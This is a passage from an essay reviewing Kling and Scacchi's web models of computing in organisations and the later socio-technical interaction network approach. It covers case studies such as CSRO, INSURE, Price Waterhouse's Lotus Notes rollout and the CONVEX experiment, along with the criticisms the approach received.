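Kraemer and Kling concluded that governments used computing to reinforce what they already did, and that it served administrative efficiency and the choices of top administrators more than the choices of citizens. The shortage of applications such as library systems supports the claim about citizens. But the largest excess over what the full list of applications would predict was in routine administration, where a systems rationalist would expect a computer to save money. Cities chose no more high-control applications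 than the list would predict. They seem to have been cautious about new services, and there is little sign that they were seeking control.

Kling and Scacchi had made political themes central in other research on computing, but they admit that relatively little behavior at CSRO or INSURE requires a strongly political explanation. CSRO researchers had argued heatedly over computer terminals, and managers responded with rules for sharing them. Large projects also got better access to the computer than small ones. This fits both a political explanation, that funding gave the large projects power, and a structural one, that CSRO depended on their grants, so its managers sensibly made other people wait.

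Two things limit how much this admission shows. Scacchi's data collection emphasized structural and interactionist themes, so he may have missed some conflicts. Kling and Scacchi also suspect that INSURE's managers had fought over the first minicomputers outside the central computing department and settled the matter before Scacchi arrived. They may be right, but without a record of the quarrel, it can't support a political reading either.

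Career interests also explain some of what Scacchi saw. INSURE's managers said new systems helped them keep skilled programmers, and CSRO's project leaders bought equipment partly to attract better researchers. Both organizations may have benefited, but they did so by giving specialists the equipment they wanted on their résumés. An analyst who considered only efficiency and political influence would miss this motive.

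### The pace and use of computing

The choice of perspective matters most for people who have no say in buying a system. AcaWiki reports that, in the survey's discussion of privacy, systems rationalists found that major institutional barriers kept organizations from routinely pooling their records about people. These researchers favored what Kling called "hygienic reform" of record keeping.

James Rule, whom Kling counted among the segmented institutionalists, studied surveillance by large organizations, including TRW, a highly centralized credit agency that held 20 million records and supplied lenders with damaging information about borrowers. Rule worried that someone could abuse such a system for political purposes, but he did not find anyone doing so. He was mainly concerned about legitimate use, because a credit agency that followed every rule could still severely limit what a person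 could do. He thought that only the expense kept organizations from collecting and using equally sensitive information.

The two sides disagreed less about current practice than about how long it would last. Rationalists relied on institutional barriers, while Rule expected organizations to collect more information as collection became cheaper. Kling thought Rule's concern was much more serious. Rule's warning, which Kling and Scacchi classed as a discrete-entity analysis, depends heavily on cost, so a web analyst would ask what else stops organizations from sharing records.

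A customer with a wrong bill depends on the company's staff to notice the mistake and to have a procedure for correcting it. Kling and Scacchi cite a 1979 study by Sterling which suggests that customers often had difficulty getting errors in automated billing corrected. Kling's survey also found that the public had trouble with errors in computer records. According to AcaWiki, he thought it naive to rely on efficiency, authority and professional standards to make computing accountable, because organizations often used computing for bureaucratic or political purposes. The alternatives he considered were regulation, law and action by citizens. He expected systems to be accountable in fields such as accounting, where the law already required it, and easier to abuse in police work.

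Kling also questioned the speed of computerization. In *Social Consequences of Computer Technology*, John McCarthy (1980) objected to two sentences in the survey. In one, Kling doubted that rapid development of a poorly understood technology could serve the public best. In the other, he doubted that researchers who gave so little systematic attention to computing would understand its subtler, long-term social features before people made "inappropriate commitments".

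McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote his short note in October 1980, seven months after the survey appeared. He argued that the long-term consequences of every action are poorly understood, and that decisions about computers are no different. People and organizations each have their own ways of deciding, and they are free to use or ignore whatever information they have. In his view there was no other mechanism for making decisions, and even a totalitarian society makes them "retail". To show how little Kling's second sentence proved, he rewrote it to be about eating ice cream, which nobody thinks should wait for a science of its long-term social effects.

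Earlier in the note, McCarthy wrote that the main effects of computers depend on how people use the opportunities they provide, and that no analyst can foresee everything people will invent. He was therefore not a technological determinist, and Kling would have agreed with much of this. McCarthy's argument requires only that each person or organization is usually the best judge of its own affairs. He did not assume, as a systems rationalist does, that everyone shares the same goals.

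The comparison with ice cream is persuasive in that a lack of research is not by itself a reason to wait. It is less persuasive when mistakes harm people who had no say in the decision. People who eat ice cream bear most of the consequences themselves, but a borrower who did not choose a credit agency's computer may lose a loan because of a false entry in its files. Kling's survey preceded McCarthy's note and so could not answer it, but it already showed that people outside an organization can suffer harms they never agreed to.

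This does not show that computing should develop more slowly, and Kling had a stronger case for giving outsiders some means of redress. A right to inspect and correct records would help the borrower however fast the technology spread, and regulators who tried to set the pace would be as uncertain about the future as everyone else. The evidence was thin anyway, because researchers had done little work on how organizations that use computers deal with the public, as Kling and Scacchi acknowledged two years later.

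### Limits of the evidence

The field studies covered few sites, and neither CSRO nor INSURE was typical. Both were wealthy, and Scacchi mostly studied skilled people who had much freedom in how they used computers. The wealth strengthens one of the findings, since a poorer insurer would presumably have found it even harder to maintain old programs while building new ones. But data-entry clerks, or staff who shared live data in an airline reservation system, might have had quite different experiences.

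Many of the other findings came from a small circle of researchers. The Riverville study and the survey of more than 700 governments both belonged to the Urban Information Systems project at Irvine. In *Rob Kling Remembered*, Kraemer (2004) recalled that he and Kling met through this project and collaborated most intensively there. Their agreement about local government is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

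Kling and Scacchi acknowledge that they used discrete-entity models as a foil and did not set out to test the two models' explanatory power. For such a test, one analyst using each model could have predicted the cost, delay and use of several systems before they were installed, and a third person could have checked the predictions later. Scacchi instead studied systems that were already in use, and he and Kling then interpreted his findings in terms of the web model. Those terms are broad enough to fit many different outcomes, so their fit with his findings is only weak evidence for the model.

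Kling and Scacchi left it to later work to develop web models for particular matters, such as negotiations over a system's design, to test web models carefully against sharply drawn alternatives, and to turn the descriptions into practical guidelines. They thought the guidelines would advise organizations to build up supporting resources early and find ways around outside constraints, such as a shortage of programmers.

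## What later sociotechnical research took from Kling and Scacchi

The word "sociotechnical" is older than the web model and came from the Tavistock Institute, a research organization in London that studied industrial work after the Second World War. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of mechanized British coal mines. Under the older method, a few men worked a short stretch of coal from start to finish and decided among themselves who did what. The mechanized "longwall" method spread the work along a much longer face and over three shifts, and each man did one task. If one shift fell behind, the next could not do its job properly. Trist and Bamforth linked the men's anxiety and low output to this way of dividing the work. Tavistock researchers came to argue that employers should design equipment and the organization of work together.

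Kling and Scacchi were therefore not the first to suggest that a machine's results depend on how people organize themselves around it. In *Behind the Terminal*, Kling (1993) explained what he thought web models added. He classed sociotechnical design among the "social process" approaches, which he credited with involving many kinds of people in designing a system, finding out what they wanted and winning their commitment. But he complained that people using these approaches rarely brought ideas about infrastructure to the design meetings. A design group could, for instance, agree on a sensible way for clerks to share their work without asking who would answer the clerks' questions a year later.

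Kling was judging a rival approach, but the difference he describes is plausible. The men in a mining team depended heavily on one another, whereas a purchasing agent at Audiola depended on programmers in another department, a minor computer manufacturer and what the local colleges taught. The web model extended the analysis to people who never enter the workplace and to decisions made years earlier.

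### Restating and extending the web model

In 1988 three information systems researchers, Walsham, Symons and Waema, condensed the model from Kling and Scacchi's 90-page chapter into a single passage, which Kling quoted at length in *Reading "All About" Computerization* (1991). In their account, computing depends on the decisions and actions of many people, which often reflect their political interests, the structures that limit them and how they define their situation. These influences match the political, structural and interactionist perspectives that the 1982 chapter treated as a suitable basis for a web model.

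The restatement is a little stronger than the original in one respect. Walsham and his colleagues wrote that macrostructures and local infrastructure "direct" the kind of service available at each point in the production lattice. Kling and Scacchi, in a phrase the passage also quotes, wrote that context, infrastructure and history constrain a system. The weaker word seems better, because a shortage of programmers can rule out a good service without determining which of several poor ones people will get.

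Kling listed some uses of the model up to that time, including studies of the American military's worldwide command and control system and of desktop computing in offices. He also described his study with Suzanne Iacono of how an organization had developed a complex inventory system. They looked for episodes that would support or undermine three explanations: rational decision making, drift and partisan politics. This study was closer to the careful testing that Kling and Scacchi had asked for in 1982, although it tested explanations of how organizations choose, not the two models of computing.

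In *Behind the Terminal*, Kling tried to make the model useful to systems analysts, who recommend what an organization should buy or build. He imagined a university department that lists its equipment as 45 microcomputers, 21 dot-matrix printers and two laser printers. The faculty have IBM computers and the dot-matrix printers, while the office staff have Apple computers and share the laser printers. If the department replaces two dot-matrix printers with two more Apple laser printers, the faculty lose equipment to the office staff, because some of the faculty's software may not work properly with the new printers. An analyst who read only the list would record an improvement for everybody.

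Kling supported the practical claim with a 1989 study he coauthored with Lepore and others. People in the study reported better working lives where their workgroup had the best-developed training and consulting. This finding fits the web model, but it would also fit if well-run workgroups tended to have both good training and contented staff. Kling added that poorer organizations, such as many public schools, sometimes had trouble using advanced computers they had received as gifts.

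### Social informatics

By the late 1990s Kling was at Indiana University, promoting the name "social informatics" for all research on computing and social life. In *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, Kling (1999) defined it as research from several disciplines that examines how people design and use information technologies, and what results, and that also considers the surrounding institutions and cultures. One reason for the new name was that the studies were scattered over journals in several fields with different vocabularies, so even specialists had trouble finding them. Kling compared the field to gerontology, which is also defined by its topic rather than its methods. A researcher could therefore work in social informatics without accepting the web model.

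Kling's main example would have fit easily into the 1982 chapter. In 1989 the consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents. The vice president in charge expected staff to adopt Notes without persuasion, which matches almost exactly the rational view of why technologies spread in the table in Kling's survey. Wanda Orlikowski, who studied the firm, found that junior consultants hardly used it. They had to bill nearly all their hours to clients, and learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours, so at about $150 an hour they would have needed a client willing to pay $3,000 or more for their training. Partners had secure jobs and could experiment a little. Tax specialists in Washington used Notes heavily because publishing their advice through it showed the rest of the firm that their office was useful.

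Everybody had the same program, so the program alone can't explain why some groups used it and others did not. Incentives are a good explanation, but Notes also suited the tax specialists' work better, because they already had advice to send to offices all over the country. A discrete-entity analyst could have predicted this better fit from the features of the software and the formal task, but would probably have missed the billing rule.

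Kling also compared two electronic journals that started in 1997. One, on artificial intelligence, put each submission through three months of signed public discussion and then confidential review. The other, on cognitive and brain sciences, had no editors. Its founder wanted anonymous readers to score the articles and software to accept those that scored well enough. Both websites worked, but the edited journal accepted five articles in its first year and received eight more submissions in the next, while the automated one posted two short articles and accepted neither. The comparison shows that a working publishing system is not enough to make a journal. It can't show that the lack of editors caused the failure, because the journals also differed in their subject and in who backed them.

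To explain the difference, Kling described each journal as a "socio-technical system" made up of people in various roles, hardware, software, techniques, support resources, and information with the rules that govern it. He had now adopted the Tavistock term and expanded it to include infrastructure.

### Socio-technical interaction networks

In *Scientific Collaboratories as Socio-Technical Interaction Networks* (2000), Kling, McKim and colleagues applied this thinking to collaboratories, which are laboratories that scientists use remotely. They objected to the "layer cake" model, in which networks, instruments and software form the lower layers and social life begins when the users arrive. The model assumes that nobody is in the laboratory before the users come or after they leave.

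In one laboratory for environmental molecular science, each major instrument had a resident scientist who chose, configured and maintained it. A researcher elsewhere had to find out what the instrument could do, learn how to prepare samples, and earn the resident scientist's trust. The resident scientist was therefore part of the collaboratory, even when no one was logged on.

A socio-technical interaction network, or STIN, is a map of such people and technologies together. Kling and his colleagues said they took the idea from web models and from actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour and others developed. Actor-network theorists study how the promoters of a technology or a scientific claim enlist people and things to support it. Kling and his colleagues thought this approach worked better for a new system than for one in routine use, when there is less enlisting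 to study. They also found that it gave analysts little guidance about which connections matter most.

They illustrated the gap with a university program that wants its graduate students, who work in departments across the campus, to talk to one another more. It could set up an email list, a web discussion board, a regular lunch or a support group for people writing dissertations. Students already read their email, though messages from the list compete with more urgent ones. They have to remember to visit the web board, and if they find nothing new they will wait longer before returning, so the board may slowly fall out of use. Email and the board both leave a written record, which may discourage students from talking about their professors, as they often want to do. These predictions are useful, but they owe as much to knowing graduate students as to any theory, and a sensible person who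 had never heard of a STIN might have made them.

The more distinctive part of the method is its two rules for deciding who belongs in the network. *Resource dependencies* link people who need something from one another, such as funders and grantees, or scientists who run an instrument and outsiders who want to use it. *Account-taking* links people to those they have in mind when they act. For example, an author deciding whether to publish in an electronic journal may think about the committee that will later decide on a promotion. The committee members belong in the journal's network, even if they never read it, because they affect who writes for it.

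Resource dependencies largely overlap with the production lattice of 1982. Account-taking adds people who contribute nothing to the service and may not know it exists. This addition matters more for a journal or a laboratory than for an inventory system, because scientists can usually take their work elsewhere.

Kling and his colleagues read many documents about these projects, and between March 1998 and November 1999 they interviewed key people who had shaped the projects. They found little in the documents about how the projects covered their costs or which institutions sustained them. An analyst who relied on public websites would therefore have missed crucial parts of the networks.

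One of their two cases was CONVEX, a particle physics experiment with members at more than a dozen institutions. For six months, physicists staffed its control room day and night while the detector collected data. Some members wrote web programs that let distant colleagues watch the instruments, and the project later put a video camera in the control room. The remote colleagues sometimes noticed that the beam had gone wrong before the people on shift did, and telephoned them. This helped the experiment collect much more data than its members had expected. But the physicists on shift had often been busy with other tasks, such as changing gas bottles, and the calls made them look inattentive. Many of them came to see the camera as surveillance, and people in the control room eventually turned it to face the ceiling.

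An analyst with a layer-cake model would have expected colleagues to share whatever the technology let them share. The remote monitoring worked, and the extra data were a benefit. But whether a picture of the control room counted as help or as supervision depended on the relationship between the people at each end. The case is good evidence that such relationships are worth studying, though an analyst would hardly need the formal rules to understand it, since anyone who had spoken to the shift workers would have heard about the camera.

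The rules are more useful in the other case, a small materials science laboratory that the researchers called MatterLab. When it opened in 1996, its rare equipment attracted outside scientists. Similar equipment then became common elsewhere, and MatterLab could not expect money for new instruments every year, yet it had to produce interesting results each year. Its director believed that outsiders now came because he was a skilled and helpful collaborator. He had an obvious motive to think so, but the laboratory did depend on visitors who no longer needed its microscopes.

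### Criticisms and replies

In *Socio-Technical Interaction Networks* (2006), Eric Meyer, a former student of Kling's, collected the objections to the approach. He conceded that it takes a great deal of work. The analyst has to gather extensive data, fit them to complicated concepts, and be good at gaining access to organizations and getting people to talk. A 2003 article by Kling and two of his coauthors had set out eight steps. The analyst identifies the people who interact with the system, their main groups, their incentives, those whom the system leaves out, the ways people already communicate, and the flow of money and other resources. The last two steps are to find the points at which designers could have chosen differently and to relate those choices to everything else. These steps clarify the work without reducing it, and Meyer still thought the approach was probably too nebulous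 to attract new researchers.

It is also hard to know where a network stops. Analysts can use resource dependencies and account-taking to decide whom to add, but not whom to leave out. Kling and his colleagues described the promotion committee in their example as a stand-in for department chairs, deans and the reviewers of research grants, all of whom a fuller diagram might include. They also repeated a story from Latour about an African villager who drowned. Latour felt that a French colleague, for whom the man had been an informant, had contributed to the death. The village elders who investigated ignored the French and blamed an aunt. Latour and the elders traced different networks because they had different theories about how people come to harm.

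Analysts could partly address this problem by no longer adding groups once another would not change their advice. This suits analysts who are helping to design something, but it is less useful to those who want to explain what happened.

Some of Meyer's colleagues worried that the approach could never fail, because any system with people and technology in it might count as a STIN. Meyer called this unresolved. It may be the wrong concern, since a STIN is more useful as a way of describing a system than as a kind of system. A fairer question is whether analysts who draw one predict better than analysts who don't. The university program could test this by setting up the web board and seeing whether it falls out of use.

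Meyer also asked whether these studies need a view to argue against. They typically begin with a "Standard Model", an optimistic account of what the technology will do, and then criticize it, much as Kling and Scacchi had done with the discrete-entity model. Meyer answered that this is part of the research's critical purpose and gives readers in other fields a story they can follow. That explains why researchers do it, but it doesn't show that anyone holds the view they criticize. A better reply is that people sometimes do hold such views. The founders of arXiv, an online archive of physics papers, made numerous claims that it had a democratizing influence on science. When Meyer and Kling looked at who posted papers there, they found that it was not making authorship more equal.

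Another objection is that researchers who study everything around a computer may say too little about the computer. Orlikowski and Iacono (2001), in *Desperately Seeking the "IT" in IT Research*, reviewed ten years of articles in a leading journal and concluded that the field had not engaged deeply with the technology itself. They were criticizing the field in general, and they drew on Kling and Scacchi's 1982 chapter in the same article. They distinguished several views of technology, including an "ensemble" view, which takes in social structures and activities along with the equipment. They contrasted the chapter, which theorized about how people come to use technologies, with Latour's theories about how technologies come to exist. The web model was therefore one of the sources of the ensemble view.

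Monteiro and Hanseth (2018), in *Social shaping of information infrastructure*, which dates from 1995, made the demand for technical detail more sharply. They criticized studies by Orlikowski, Walsham and others that used structuration theory, an account of how people's actions and social structures shape each other. They quoted Kling in support, because he had called it a "convenient fiction" to ignore the differences between technologies, and they did not criticize his models. But their own example sets a standard that one can apply to his work. Norwegian pharmacies wanted electronic prescriptions to carry the six-digit numbers they used for drugs. Doctors did not have these numbers, so this small technical choice meant somebody had to supply them with a list, update it every month and decide who would pay.

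By that standard, the web model does fairly well. Kling and Scacchi's account of Audiola's trouble hiring programmers depends on DATAMAZE running on only one manufacturer's computers. The study of CONVEX does less well because it describes what the remote displays measured but includes little about how they were designed. Kling and his colleagues did describe a "highly intertwined" version of their model, in which an analyst may examine any piece of equipment, such as an internet router, to see what its designers assumed about the people around it, though they added that the analyst leaves some pieces unexamined. The approach therefore permits technical detail but does not require it, so the amount in a study depends on who writes it.

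### Later use

Several researchers took up the approach in the first few years. Scacchi applied it to the loosely connected developers of open-source software. Eschenfelder and Chase studied web systems at four large American manufacturers and found that people who seemed peripheral, such as those who filled orders, were key to how the systems fared. The method should be good at producing such findings, because it requires analysts to look beyond the official users.

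Meyer found that most of those who used STINs were Kling's close colleagues or former students. Kling died in 2003, soon after the main article appeared, and only ten published articles had cited it by the end of 2005. Meyer pointed out that a work with few early citations can still be widely cited later, as Latour's best-known book had just 38 citations in its first two years and more than 2,000 later. He also reported Alice Robbin's harsher judgment that Kling had not generally created or extended theory, but had borrowed theories and methods as he needed them to bring neglected facts to light. Meyer preferred to call the STIN approach a "strategy" because he thought it was neither a theory nor a proper method.

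Researchers in 2025 and 2026 seem to have made little use of the web model or of STINs to study AI systems.
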